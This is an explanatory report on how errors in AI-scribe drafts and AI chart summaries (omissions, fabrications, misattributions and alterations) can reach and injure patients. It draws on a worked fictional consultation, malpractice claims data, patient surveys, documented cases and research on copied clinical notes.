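# Which Errors in AI-Drafted Medical Records Lead to Patient Harm

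## How an AI draft becomes part of the record, and how an error in it can reach a patient

A medical record is the collection of notes, letters, lists and test results that clinicians keep about a patient. Doctors and nurses who have never met the patient rely on it when they prescribe, operate or decide to wait. Until recently, people typed, dictated or copied nearly all of its prose. AI systems now draft a growing part of it, most often through an AI scribe, which is software that listens to a consultation or reads its transcript and drafts the clinical note. A clinician then checks the draft and signs it. Some drafts omit facts, include invented ones, or attach a true fact to the wrong person or date. Researchers who test scribes mostly count these errors, but counting them doesn't show which ones injure patients.

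The software is already common. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that in a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, 73% used "ambient documentation", the industry's name for AI scribes. The share is lower among individual doctors, presumably in part because a hospital can answer yes when only some of its clinics have the tool. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. *Ambient AI in primary care* reported that of 1,003 British general practitioners who answered an online survey in August 2025, 14% used an AI scribe and another 39% meant to start soon.

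### From conversation to signed note

A doctor who dictates a note decides what goes into it. An AI scribe instead uses several programs to turn an ordinary conversation into a note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) divides this process into three computational stages, each of which receives only the output of the previous stage.

First, a microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop records the visit as digital audio. Later stages have no information about anything that nobody says aloud, such as where a patient points when saying "here" or what a doctor feels when examining an abdomen but doesn't mention.

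Speech recognition then converts the sound into a transcript by estimating which words best fit the signal. Noise, overlapping voices, accents and rare drug names make the estimate less accurate. Dutch-speaking cardiologists report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that their scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). At this stage the software may also group speech by voice and guess whether each speaker is the clinician, the patient or a relative. A wrong guess can attribute correctly transcribed words to the wrong person, so that a doctor's question appears as the patient's statement.

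In the last stage, a large language model receives the transcript and formatting instructions, then generates the draft by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation. Because it has to condense the transcript, it leaves some details out. It also tends, as Kuhn describes, to complete familiar clinical patterns and overstate certainty, and the draft reads smoothly whether or not it is right. The same cardiologists once found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had talked about cancer treatment.

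The clinician then checks the draft. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The scribe there drafts up to four parts of a note (history, examination, results, and assessment and plan), and the clinician chooses which to insert. The interviewees described correcting misheard words, adding that the patient had denied certain symptoms, and restoring a "possibly" or "likely" that the draft had dropped. Once the clinician signs the draft, it becomes part of the record and the clinician is responsible for it. Later readers generally cannot see what the AI wrote and what the clinician changed.

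The amount of editing at this step varies widely. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) examined 960 notes from a two-month pilot at another Californian health system. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they changed nothing in 14.9% of the notes. A correct draft needs no edits, so an unedited note is not by itself evidence of carelessness.

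### Summaries of existing charts

AI also summarises existing records. In the hospital survey, 33% of hospitals used it to summarise charts for handovers between nurses, and 26% for patient transfers between places of care. The American Medical Association found that the share of American physicians who use AI chart summaries rose from 12% in 2024 to 28% in early 2026.

An AI chart summary is drawn from existing text, often years of it by many hands, rather than from a recording. Errors in that text can therefore pass into the summary even when the model condenses it faithfully. The text also mixes drugs that a doctor stopped in 2019 with drugs started last week. A scribe's draft goes to someone who was in the room and can check it against memory, but a chart summary often goes to someone who has not met the patient. That reader has to open the chart to check the summary, and often wanted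 the summary because there was no time to read the chart.

There is little research on the safety of these summaries. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a review of 30 papers on medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risk to patients from the model's errors. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, raters scored AI-written summaries for emergency patients 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety, compared with 4.50 for physician-written ones.

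### Four kinds of error in one invented consultation

Margaret Ellis, a fictional 71-year-old patient, sees her family doctor about a painful left knee. Her husband John sits in. She mentions that penicillin once made her throat swell, and that she takes 5 mg of ramipril a day for her blood pressure. When they discuss painkillers, John says he has to avoid ibuprofen because he takes warfarin, which slows clotting. The doctor examines the knee and recommends paracetamol and exercises. Nobody mentions a specialist, and the doctor asks Margaret to come back in six weeks if the knee is no better.

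The scribe drafts a tidy, plausible note that contains four errors: "Left knee pain. Takes warfarin and ramipril 10 mg daily. Plan: paracetamol and exercises; referred to orthopaedics; review in six weeks if no better."

The penicillin reaction is missing. An omission is a clinically relevant fact that was in the source and is absent from the record.

The referral to orthopaedics is a fabrication, meaning that nothing in the source supports it. Many studies call this a hallucination. KFF Health News gives nearly the same example from real use, where a draft says the doctor plans to refer the patient to a neurologist or follow up in two weeks, though the doctor may never have mentioned either.

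The ramipril error is an alteration, because the drug and the patient are right but a detail is wrong. Recording the wrong side of the body would also be an alteration.

The warfarin error is a misattribution, because someone in the room does take warfarin but the draft records it for the wrong person. Clinicians at Irvine told Guo and colleagues about one draft that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's, and another that included a discussion of chemotherapy orders because a nurse had come in to talk about someone else. A draft can also give a fact the wrong time, source or status. In the Californian pilot, one draft attributed the clinician's remark about side effects to the patient. A draft gets the status wrong when it records a suspected diagnosis as established.

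Fabrication and misattribution are easy to confuse because both leave an unsupported statement about the patient in the record. Only misattribution starts from a real fact, which may make it harder to catch at review. A doctor who skims the Ellis draft will remember hearing the word "warfarin" but will have no memory of an orthopaedic referral.

Fabrication, misattribution and alteration are all commission errors, since each puts wrong content into the record. A lost fact can be an error of omission or commission, depending on what the draft says in its place. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, software that recorded medication histories entered a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known", and the researchers classed this as a commission error. If the Ellis draft had said "no known allergies", its error would also have been one of commission rather than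 omission.

### Where studies draw the lines

Researchers have no common set of categories for these errors. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians about accidental omissions, hallucinations and "accidental inclusions" (real information from the visit that the AI wrongly included or misattributed). In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) sorted errors into omissions, additions, "wrong output" and irrelevant or misplaced text. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) used omissions, hallucinations and "factual inaccuracies", which contradict the audio. Under these definitions, the four errors in the Ellis draft would be classified roughly as follows.

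| Error in the Ellis draft | Taylor and colleagues | Biro and colleagues | Draper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing penicillin reaction (omission) | Accidental omission | Omission | Omission |
| Invented referral (fabrication) | Hallucination | Addition | Hallucination |
| Husband's warfarin (misattribution) | Accidental inclusion | Wrong output | Factual inaccuracy or hallucination |
| Ramipril 10 mg for 5 mg (alteration) | Accidental inclusion or hallucination | Wrong output | Factual inaccuracy |

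Only Taylor and colleagues come close to counting misattributions in notes separately. Other studies group errors like the husband's warfarin with other kinds, so a reader cannot tell from the published totals how many there were. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, count misattributions in the transcript, where the term means a line of dialogue under the wrong speaker's name. That error may not reach the note, and a language model can misattribute a fact even from a transcript that labels every speaker correctly.

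Of these terms, "hallucination" has the least consistent definition. *Beyond human ears* reports that some studies use it only for factual inaccuracies, while others include clinical inconsistencies and omissions. Reported rates in studies of medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, but it is hard to judge the models from these rates without knowing what each study counted.

Even omission, on which the three schemes seem to agree, is defined in two ways. Draper and colleagues looked for clinical details that were in the transcript but missing from the note. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians whether the draft lacked anything they would have written. The first method can detect missing details that no doctor would have bothered to record, but it misses any finding the doctor saw and didn't say aloud, because the transcript lacks it too.

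### From an error to an injury

Suppose Margaret's doctor signs the draft without noticing that the penicillin reaction is missing. A month later she goes to an urgent-care clinic with a chest infection, and a doctor who does not know her opens the note. He finds no allergy listed and prescribes amoxicillin, a penicillin he would otherwise have avoided. The pharmacist's screen shows no warning. Margaret does not recognise the drug's name, takes the first tablet, and her throat swells.

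Six things had to happen: the scribe made the error, it survived review, someone who could act on it read the note, it changed his decision, no other safeguard stopped it, and the drug injured her. If any link fails, the error stays in the record and does no harm, at least this time. For a whole kind of error the chain becomes a product:

**expected harm = number of errors × miss rate × chance of being acted on × chance that no later safeguard stops it × severity**

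Each chance applies only to the errors that got through the previous step. For instance, the second is a share of the errors that reviewers missed, not of all errors.

A test of an AI scribe measures the number of errors, which grows with use as well as with the error rate. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, mention one large medical group whose scribes produced more than 2.5 million notes within a year. At that volume, an error that occurs in one note in a thousand would occur in more than 2,500 notes.

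The miss rate is the share of errors of a given kind that the reviewer fails to correct, and it probably differs between kinds. A doctor can spot a wrong drug by recognising that a word on the screen is wrong, but to spot a missing allergy she has to recall that the patient mentioned one. Biro and colleagues point out that this gets harder when she reviews her notes after seeing several more patients. Review still cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation. But clinicians may not keep checking that carefully. "Humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time," the physician Robert Wachter told KFF Health News.

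The chance that an error is acted on is the chance that a clinician reads the note and makes a different decision because of the error. Much of a note never influences any decision. One draft in the Californian pilot included the patient's ability to use a computer, which probably wouldn't affect any treatment. Later clinicians look up drugs, allergies, diagnoses and plans. They act on an omission when they treat the patient as if the missing fact were untrue, as the urgent-care doctor did. With an invented referral, by contrast, everyone believes something false. They assume that Margaret is on a waiting list, so nobody refers her.

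Propagation, the spread of an error from one document to others, makes the error more likely to reach a patient because more people and systems read it. Ekstrom (2026) writes in *Beyond Time Saved* that notes guide handoffs between clinicians, billing codes and decisions about continuing care, among other things. Togunwa and Platt add disease registries, automated alerts and the predictive models that hospitals train on their own records. Clinicians also copy old text into new notes, and an AI chart summary can pick up the error from either the old note or the new one.

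Later safeguards, such as a pharmacist, a software alert, a blood test or a patient who objects, can still stop a wrong decision. They are less independent than they appear because several of them rely on the same record. An allergy alert compares a new prescription with the allergies on file, so it won't appear if the allergy is missing from that list too. The false warfarin entry will instead trigger needless warnings about drugs that are safe for Margaret, and a clinician may look into one of them and find the mistake.

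The last factor is severity, which is how bad the injury is if nothing prevents it. A swollen throat can be fatal, while a doubled dose of ramipril may lower Margaret's blood pressure enough to make her faint. The missing orthopaedic appointment would probably leave her in pain for some months.

A rarer error can do more total harm than a common one. In an invented example, 1,000 drafts contain 60 omissions and 10 misattributions. Reviewers miss 70% of the omissions, later clinicians act on 5% of those, half of these get past the remaining safeguards, and each does 2 points of harm, for a total of 60 × 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 = 2.1. Reviewers miss 50% of the misattributions, clinicians act on 30% of those, half again get past the safeguards, and each does 4 points of harm, for a total of 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 4 = 3.0. If clinicians acted on only 15% of the missed misattributions, the total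 would fall to 1.5, below that of the omissions. The ranking therefore depends on how often clinicians act on each type of missed error, which tests of scribes do not measure.

The formula also works better for narrow kinds of error than for broad ones. For example, "omissions" include both a missing allergy and missing small talk about the weather, so an average over the whole category doesn't describe either one.

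### Counts, ratings and harm

Studies of AI drafts report three things that are easily confused. An error count is the number of errors of each kind that the researchers found. A severity rating is a clinician's judgement of how much harm an error could do if nobody corrected it. Downstream harm is injury, delay or wrong treatment that happened because someone relied on the record.

The most common type of error can be rated serious less often than rarer types. Draper and colleagues ran eight acted consultations through seven commercial scribes, and omissions made up 83.8% of the errors. Four doctors then rated the seriousness of each error from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4 or more for 18.8% of the hallucinations and 17.6% of the factual inaccuracies, but for only 5.3% of the omissions. Omissions were so numerous, however, that they still made up 60% of all the errors rated that high.

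A rating of potential harm is a prediction, and it covers only some of the steps between an error in a draft and an injury to a patient. Physicians in the Californian pilot found an error with potential for serious harm in 19 of 356 drafts (5.3%). They could still correct the drafts they were rating, so the figure includes no injuries and doesn't estimate how many would have followed. Draper and colleagues say that a full risk assessment would have to combine their severity score with a probability.

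The ratings also mix the last factor in the formula with the chance that someone acts on the error. The top of the pilot's scale means "serious and imminent risk of harm", and a physician judging risk is already thinking about whether anyone would act on the error. Draper and colleagues define a 4 partly by whether the error affects treatment or delays a diagnosis, which assumes that someone acted on it. Multiplying such a score by a separate chance of being acted on counts some of that chance twice.

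Almost no one has measured harm that has actually occurred. Leung (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, repeats an earlier author's warning that nobody systematically collects data on how many clinical errors or bad outcomes trace back to the use of medical scribes. In October 2026, Ekstrom still described the harms of AI scribes as plausible and measurable, and explicitly did not claim that anyone had established them. The known cases in which investigators traced an injury to a particular line in a chart mostly involve records that people wrote.

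## Malpractice claims, patients' reports and individual cases

When a patient sues over an injury, lawyers and medical experts read the record line by line, so malpractice claims are an obvious place to look for harmful errors. Candello, a division of the malpractice insurer CRICO, pools cases from insurers across the United States and holds about a third of the country's claims. In 2024 it published *For the record*, an analysis of documentation unrelated to the voice technology review of the same name. The analysis covered more than 65,000 cases that closed between 2014 and 2023, and 20% of them involved at least one documentation failure, according to CRICO's *National Study Highlights the Magnitude of Clinical Documentation Errors on Malpractice Risk* (2024). Given those dates, people must have typed, dictated or copied nearly all of the notes.

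### What the claims data measure

The best-known result is that the odds of a case ending in a payment were 2.4 times as high (140% higher) when it involved a documentation failure. Reading odds as probabilities exaggerates the difference. Among surgical cases, for example, 53% of those with a documentation failure closed with a payment, compared with 31% of the rest. The odds of a payment were therefore 2.5 times as high (53 to 47, compared with 31 to 69), but a payment was only 1.7 times as likely.

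David Feldman, a physician who advises Candello, gives the odds for some types of failure. Guarino and Tremont add a figure for consent in *The Critical Role of Clinical Documentation in Medical Liability*.

| Type of failure | Share of cases with a documentation failure | Odds of payment, compared with cases without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical findings missing or insufficient | about 30% | 2.8 times |
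| Reasons for a decision not recorded | just over 10% | 3.6 times |
| Consent discussion poorly recorded | over 10% | almost 2 times |
| Illegible entry | under 5% | 3.8 times |

Guarino and Tremont also list inconsistent entries and altered records (records that someone changed afterwards, not ones that were wrong from the start), but they give no odds for either. They have no category for false statements as such. Some false statements presumably count as inconsistent entries because another part of the chart contradicts them. If the whole chart repeats the same false statement, an analyst may not notice a documentation failure. These figures therefore can't be used to rank omissions against commission errors.

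The odds in this table are also a poor guide to how dangerous each failure is. Illegible entries have the highest odds, but Adam Schaffer, who analyses patient safety data at CRICO, told Guarino and Tremont that bad handwriting is probably a proxy for other bad habits. A doctor who scrawls a few lines is also likely to leave out findings and reasons. AI drafts are never illegible, so an evaluation that based its penalties on these odds would give the largest penalty to an error that AI drafts don't make.

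Injuries were more severe in cases with documentation failures. Half of these cases involved a high-severity injury or a death, compared with 41% of other cases, and in anaesthesiology the figures were 55% and 31%. Bad records caused some of these injuries, but an emergency can also cause the gap in the record. Feldman points out that when a patient in an emergency department deteriorates quickly, or a labour suddenly goes wrong, staff rightly look after the patient instead of writing.

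### Records that injure patients and records that lose cases

A missing entry can lose a doctor a malpractice case even if it harmed no one. PLUS's *The Hidden Liability in Your EMR* (2025), an article by two defence lawyers for an association of liability professionals, gives the example of a doctor whose patient alleges a missed diagnosis. The doctor did the right test but didn't record the normal result. The omission made no difference to the patient's care, but it lets the patient's lawyer credibly claim that the doctor never did the test. Billing records may help his defence, as may testimony that he always does this test and never records normal results.

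Feldman describes surgeons who dictate the report of an operation months later, when the patient may already have had several complications. Such a report is very hard to defend because it looks like an excuse, but it cannot have caused complications that occurred before it was written. Similarly, failing to record a consent discussion that took place can make a claim harder to defend without having caused the patient's injury.

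Laura O'Neill, a claims representative, explained on a CRICO podcast that courts rely on the record because the events are often many years old by the time of a trial, and memories carry less weight. She added that opposing lawyers use sparse notes to portray a clinician as careless or incompetent. So missing documentation matters in court even when the medical dispute is about something else. Most claims aren't mainly about documentation, according to *Tipping the Scales*, a summary of the Candello findings by the American malpractice insurer Copic.

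CRICO's earlier *Reducing the Occurrence of Malpractice Cases Involving Insufficient Documentation* comes closer to separating the two problems. It distinguishes care that wasn't given because a later clinician lacked information ("what wasn't done") from sound care that nobody can prove was given ("what wasn't noted"). CRICO's *Documentation Gaps Increase the Risk of a Malpractice Defendant Being Held Responsible* (2020) applies a similar distinction to 5,410 cases with documentation problems. In 58%, a failure to record findings or reasoning properly had affected the event that injured the patient. In another 34%, the record mainly made the case harder to defend.

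If the same split held in the later data, records would have contributed to the injury in about 12% of all claims (58% of 20%). This estimate is rough because the two analyses cover different years and may define a documentation failure differently. It also does not measure how often bad records injure patients who never sue.

The odds of payment rose by similar amounts in the two groups, by 76% when poor records had impaired later care and by 90% when they had made the claim harder to defend. After the analysts adjusted for the severity of the injury, the records that had impaired care raised the payment rate more.

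CRICO describes the worst of the 5,410 cases as those in which missing documentation misled the next clinician. The record typically lacked an assessment, a test result, or any sign that a visit or phone call had taken place. This is evidence that omissions injure people, in the same way as the missing allergy in the Ellis example, but the claims don't allow a fair comparison with false entries.

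Claims probably undercount notes that record examinations that never took place. If a note says "lungs clear" although the doctor never listened to the chest, the error could delay a diagnosis of pneumonia. In court, however, the note is evidence that the examination took place, and a plaintiff would have to prove otherwise, often from memory. The false entry therefore strengthens the defence, whereas leaving out a real examination weakens it. AI scribes do make this kind of error. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told Shryock (2025), in *Are AI scribes safe?*, of AI notes that documented physical examinations that never happened.

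### What patients find in their own notes

Patients can sometimes catch errors that don't appear in malpractice claims, because they know, for instance, whether anyone listened to their chest. For *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (2020), Bell, Delbanco and colleagues invited 136,815 patients of three American health systems to answer an online survey about their visit notes in 2017. Of those who replied, 22,889 had read at least one note in the previous year and answered the questions about mistakes. Among these readers, 21.1% had found something they believed was wrong, other than spelling or typing errors. Of those who had, 42.3% called the worst mistake somewhat or very serious. This amounts to 9% of all the readers, and 2% of all the readers had found a mistake they called very serious.

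At two of the three health systems, patients could describe the mistake in their own words. Bell and colleagues sorted 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes, some of which fell into more than one category. The main categories were these:

| What the mistake was about | Share of descriptions | One patient's example |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis | 27.5% | The note recorded lung cancer that the patient had never had |
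| Medical history | 23.9% | A pianist came about pain in the hand, and the note said there was none |
| Medications or allergies | 14.0% | Another doctor was using a note with a tenfold dosing error for an infusion |
| Tests, procedures or results | 8.4% | The note gave 25 mm for a measurement of 2.5 mm |
| Physical examination | 6.7% | The note described examinations that nobody had done |
| Communication at the visit | 6.7% | The doctor recorded a discussion of risks that had not happened |
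| Wrong patient | 6.5% | The plan to change a drug rested on someone else's blood results |
| Side of the body | 3.4% | The note named the wrong eye for coming surgery |

Most of these categories describe what a mistake is about rather than what kind of mistake it is. "Medications or allergies", for instance, includes both severe allergies that the note left out and drugs that it listed with the wrong dose. Two categories each match one kind of error, since notes about the wrong patient are misattributions and notes that give the wrong side of the body are alterations.

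The 6.5% is a minimum for misattribution, because a record can also attribute a fact to the right person at the wrong time. Patients complained that drugs they had stopped were still listed as active. One patient had been sober for six years, but the record said "drinks socially", and new doctors believed it. Another was in recovery, but the history still described active drug use. Such entries may once have been true, and their wording doesn't show that they are out of date.

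By the patients' accounts, some of these mistakes had consequences. One patient received a physiotherapy referral for the wrong part of the body, which led to two more clinic visits and a significant delay in treatment. Another had an early, non-invasive breast condition that a note recorded as "disseminated cancer", and a second physician sent condolences. The patient with the 2.5 mm measurement was pregnant, and her clinician had advised an abortion because an embryonic sac of 25 mm with nothing visible inside would mean that the pregnancy had failed. She compared the note with the ultrasound report and found the misplaced decimal point.

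Bell and colleagues didn't check the patients' reports against the charts or follow what happened to the patients. Some complaints may be disagreements rather than errors, and only 21.7% of the people invited replied. The figures are percentages of patients, many of whom had read several notes, so they can't be compared with the error rates per note in studies of AI scribes. Patients in fair or poor health were nearly twice as likely as healthier ones to report a serious mistake. They may have longer and more complicated records, but a mistake is also most likely to hurt them.

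Patients' reports probably over-represent commission errors, while malpractice claims over-represent omissions. A patient will immediately recognise a false diagnosis of lung cancer in their note, but may not notice that an abnormal test result is missing if they never heard about the test. Patients did notice some omissions of things they already knew, including symptoms they had described at length.

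### A wrong dose, a lost lymph node and a missing allergy

The most fully documented injury in this section began with speech that was transcribed into a draft, long before AI scribes existed. Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old diabetic woman from Daphne, Alabama, died in 2008 after receiving ten times her dose of insulin (Associated Press, *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death*, 2012). *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal* (Rubin, Russell and Cohn, 2013) describes the steps that led to her death, based on the court case.

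Juno went to Thomas Hospital with a clogged dialysis port. She developed complications soon after returning home, and her physician arranged for her to enter a rehabilitation facility. He dictated a discharge summary and her medication orders, including 8 units of Levemir, a long-acting insulin. The hospital sent the dictation to an American company, which passed it to two subcontractors in India. Their typists wrote 80 units, which is an alteration.

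The draft came back to the hospital for the physician to check and sign, but he had not yet done so when a nurse needed the medication list. The records department was scanning the original forms, so she couldn't get at them. She copied the drugs from the unsigned summary onto an admission order that already carried the physician's signature, which made the 80 units look like a doctor's order.

Staff at the rehabilitation facility gave Juno the dose, and her heart and breathing stopped. The staff resuscitated her, but she never regained consciousness and died eight days later. A jury found the hospital and the transcription companies negligent and awarded her family $140 million. The hospital called the verdict excessive and said it would appeal.

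Nobody reviewed the draft, and because the order was signed, the next reader couldn't tell. The only remaining safeguard was for someone to notice that the dose was odd. Rubin and colleagues think a quick look at a drug reference might have prompted the nurse to call a physician or pharmacist, but neither she nor anyone at the facility questioned the dose. A wrong dose of insulin is especially dangerous because a nurse can give exactly the amount written within minutes, without having to interpret it.

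One of Bell and colleagues' respondents described a physician who acted on an error in a summary, although the patient's account is the only evidence for this. A detailed pathology report listed three lymph nodes that contained cancer, but its summary listed two. The physician had read only the summary, and the number of affected nodes helps determine the stage of a cancer and the choice of treatment. The patient read both documents and told the physician, who changed the plan.

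The summary left out a node, but the error is an alteration under the definitions used here because the summary gave a definite, false number. A summary that said only "positive lymph nodes" would have omitted the count, and the physician might then have opened the full report to find it, but the false number gave no reason to look. Anyone who relies on an AI chart summary is in the same position as this physician, except that the patient may not have read the summary.

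Another respondent reported a plainer omission. The patient had previously had anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, and found before going into the operating room that the record didn't list the allergy. The patient described no injury, but an unconscious patient couldn't have caught the error.

### Complaints about AI-drafted notes

Very few cases against AI scribes have been publicly documented. In September 2026, Healthcare Dive reported that there were no public malpractice cases tied to them. "That doesn't mean there are zero," Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told the publication, because such suits often take a long time to work through the legal system. The public record so far consists mainly of complaints from patients who read what the software wrote.

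*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) recounts a case from an Australian broadcaster's report. Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let an AI scribe document her first appointment with a urologist. After kidney stone surgery in March 2026, she read in the specialist's letter to her family doctor that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, and that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, and said the error seemed to come from the dictation or transcription process, but could not determine how it had happened.

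Green was upset and worried about her ongoing workplace injury claim. The medical risk was that the letter's mushroom explanation for the bleeding could have led her family doctor to stop looking for the real cause. Nothing in the account suggests that the doctor stopped looking.

Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, collected several more complaints, four of which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. One scribe dropped "null" from "null demyelination", and the patient heard that they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. Another replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The fourth left out a consultant's instruction for the patient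 to request a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

Four of these five complaints, including Green's, concern wrong content. In one of the four, the scribe dropped the word "null", which left a false diagnosis in the record. Only the migraine complaint concerns missing content. In Draper and colleagues' test of scribes, by contrast, most errors were omissions. This difference would be expected if patients notice false statements more readily than missing ones, but five complaints that reached the press cannot establish any rate. None of the five accounts includes a physical injury.

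Some injuries have probably gone unrecognised. *The Cost of Medical Error in Massachusetts* (2025), from the Betsy Lehman Center, a state patient safety agency, estimates that hospitals miss over 85% of the harm to their own patients on average. The agency adds that harm is even less likely to be detected in outpatient care, where many AI scribes are used. In a survey summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, only about half of the patients and families who had seen a serious mistake in a note reported it. Some found no clear way to do so.

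The way the law treats AI scribes may also hide their part in an injury. Topaz told Shryock that American vendors usually class them as administrative tools, outside Food and Drug Administration oversight, and that contracts push liability onto clinicians and their organisations. According to Stanciuc, Britain's medicines and devices regulator had also not classified them as medical devices by the end of August 2026. If a patient sues, the insurer may therefore record the case as poor documentation by the doctor.

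Suppose Margaret Ellis sues after the amoxicillin makes her throat swell. The signed note contains no penicillin allergy. It looks the same whether she never mentioned the reaction, the scribe left it out or her doctor deleted it, and by the time of the trial her doctor may not remember. If the clinic had kept the audio, it would show whether she mentioned the reaction. Without it, she would have only her own testimony that she did. But a patient may not be able to obtain the recording. According to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, a Washington State judge ruled in 2026 that exam-room audio serves administrative purposes and is like handwritten notes. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes a legal dispute over the recording of a telehealth visit and suggests that more may follow.

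## Studies of copied text and how errors spread

Research on copied text shows what can happen to an error after other clinicians reuse the note that contains it. This research starts with the record, unlike lawsuits and complaints, which lead back to the record from an injured or angry patient.

Copy-paste means reproducing text from elsewhere in a record without retyping it. With copy-forward, a clinician starts today's note from an earlier one and edits whatever has changed. Some record systems also fill in text automatically. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review of 51 publications, treats all of these as copying.

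### How much text clinicians copy

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed all of the notes on adult patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system from 2015 to 2020, about 104 million notes on nearly two million people. The study's software marked a word as a duplicate if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. Of the 33 billion words, 50.1% were duplicates. Slightly over half of the duplicate text came from earlier notes by the same author, and the rest from notes by other people.

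The share of duplicated text rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of this rise may be an artefact because the collection began in 2015, so text that a doctor copied that year from a 2014 note would presumably have counted as new. The software could not detect paraphrases, so the true amount of repetition is probably higher than the measured 50.1%.

Duplicate text can be accurate. A record of a 1998 operation is still correct in the tenth note, and copying it forward keeps it where the next reader will look. Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a rational response to software that requires a separate document for every visit. In one survey that Tsou and colleagues cite, 82% of physicians wanted copying to continue.

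The review's best-known figure, that 66% to 90% of clinicians routinely copy, combines surveys that asked different questions. In one, 66% of medical students said they often copied their own notes. In the other, 90% of physicians said they used copying at all for daily hospital notes. Results from chart reviews vary even more. One found copied material in 10.8% of outpatient notes, and another found it in 82% of trainee doctors' intensive care notes. More worryingly, in a survey of 143 dermatology trainees, 83% said they copied another author's account of a patient's history without confirming that it was accurate.

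### Copying and diagnostic errors

Tsou and colleagues found only two studies that related copying to how patients fared. The more widely quoted one, *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013), covered a year of primary care visits at a Veterans Affairs facility and a private health system. Software searched all 212,165 visits and flagged those after which the patient had an unplanned hospital stay or came back for more care within 14 days. Physicians then read 1,957 records, including some from visits the software hadn't flagged, and looked for diagnoses that the clinician had missed despite having enough information to make or pursue them.

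| What followed the visit | Records read | Diagnostic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned hospital stay within 14 days | 674 | 141 (20.9%) |
| Another visit within 14 days | 669 | 36 (5.4%) |
| Neither (control visits) | 614 | 13 (2.1%) |
| Total | 1,957 | 190 |

The clinician had pasted earlier progress notes into the visit note in 14 of the 190 errors (7.4%). Copying mistakes contributed to 5 of those 14 errors (35.7%), or 2.6% of all 190.

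Later accounts often misstate this last figure. The review's abstract says that copying "led to" 2.6% of errors in which a missed diagnosis required unplanned care, and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, repeats the claim in nearly the same words. But Singh and colleagues found only that copying contributed to the errors, and 13 of the 190 errors came from control visits, which were not followed by an unplanned return. Dividing the 190 errors by the 212,165 visits also does not give an error rate, because nobody read most of the records. If 2.1% of all unflagged visits contained an error, as in the control sample, the two sites would have had more than 4,000 errors that year.

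The share is also based on only five cases. Allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Singh and colleagues don't describe the five copying mistakes, so readers can't tell whether they were omissions or false statements. The visits took place in 2006 and 2007, and clinicians may copy more now.

The other study concerned people with diabetes whose doctors recorded advice about diet, exercise or weight. When doctors wrote the advice afresh, one extra session a month was associated with a more than fourfold increase in the rate at which patients reached their blood sugar target. Copied advice had no such association. Some of the copied advice may have been fabricated, recording conversations that never happened. But doctors who write fresh notes may also be more attentive in other ways, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

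Copying seldom appears in malpractice data. CRICO found problems with electronic records in about 1% of the cases that closed between 2017 and 2021, and about a third of those, or roughly one case in 300 overall, involved copied or pre-filled text. These cases were more likely than others to end in a payment, though the average payment was about the same.

### A missed heart disease and a drug that nobody ordered

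The Joint Commission warns hospitals about copied text by describing a man whom an emergency department newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The department also suspected heart disease and told him to see his primary care doctor for a stress test, which shows how the heart responds to exertion. He saw the doctor 12 times over the next two years. The doctor copied the same assessment and plan from visit to visit and never diagnosed the heart disease. The man died of a heart attack, and the doctor was liable for his death.

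Neither the Joint Commission nor Tsou and colleagues reproduce the copied plan. It probably left out the suspected heart disease and the stress test. If so, the error was an omission that lasted two years because each note started from the previous one. Adam Schaffer of CRICO describes a similar danger he calls copy-and-paste clinical reasoning, in which a doctor attributes a symptom to an existing condition without considering a new diagnosis. In the two-year case, the copying may have been a sign of the doctor's inattention rather than its cause, and a doctor who retyped the plan 12 times might have missed the disease too.

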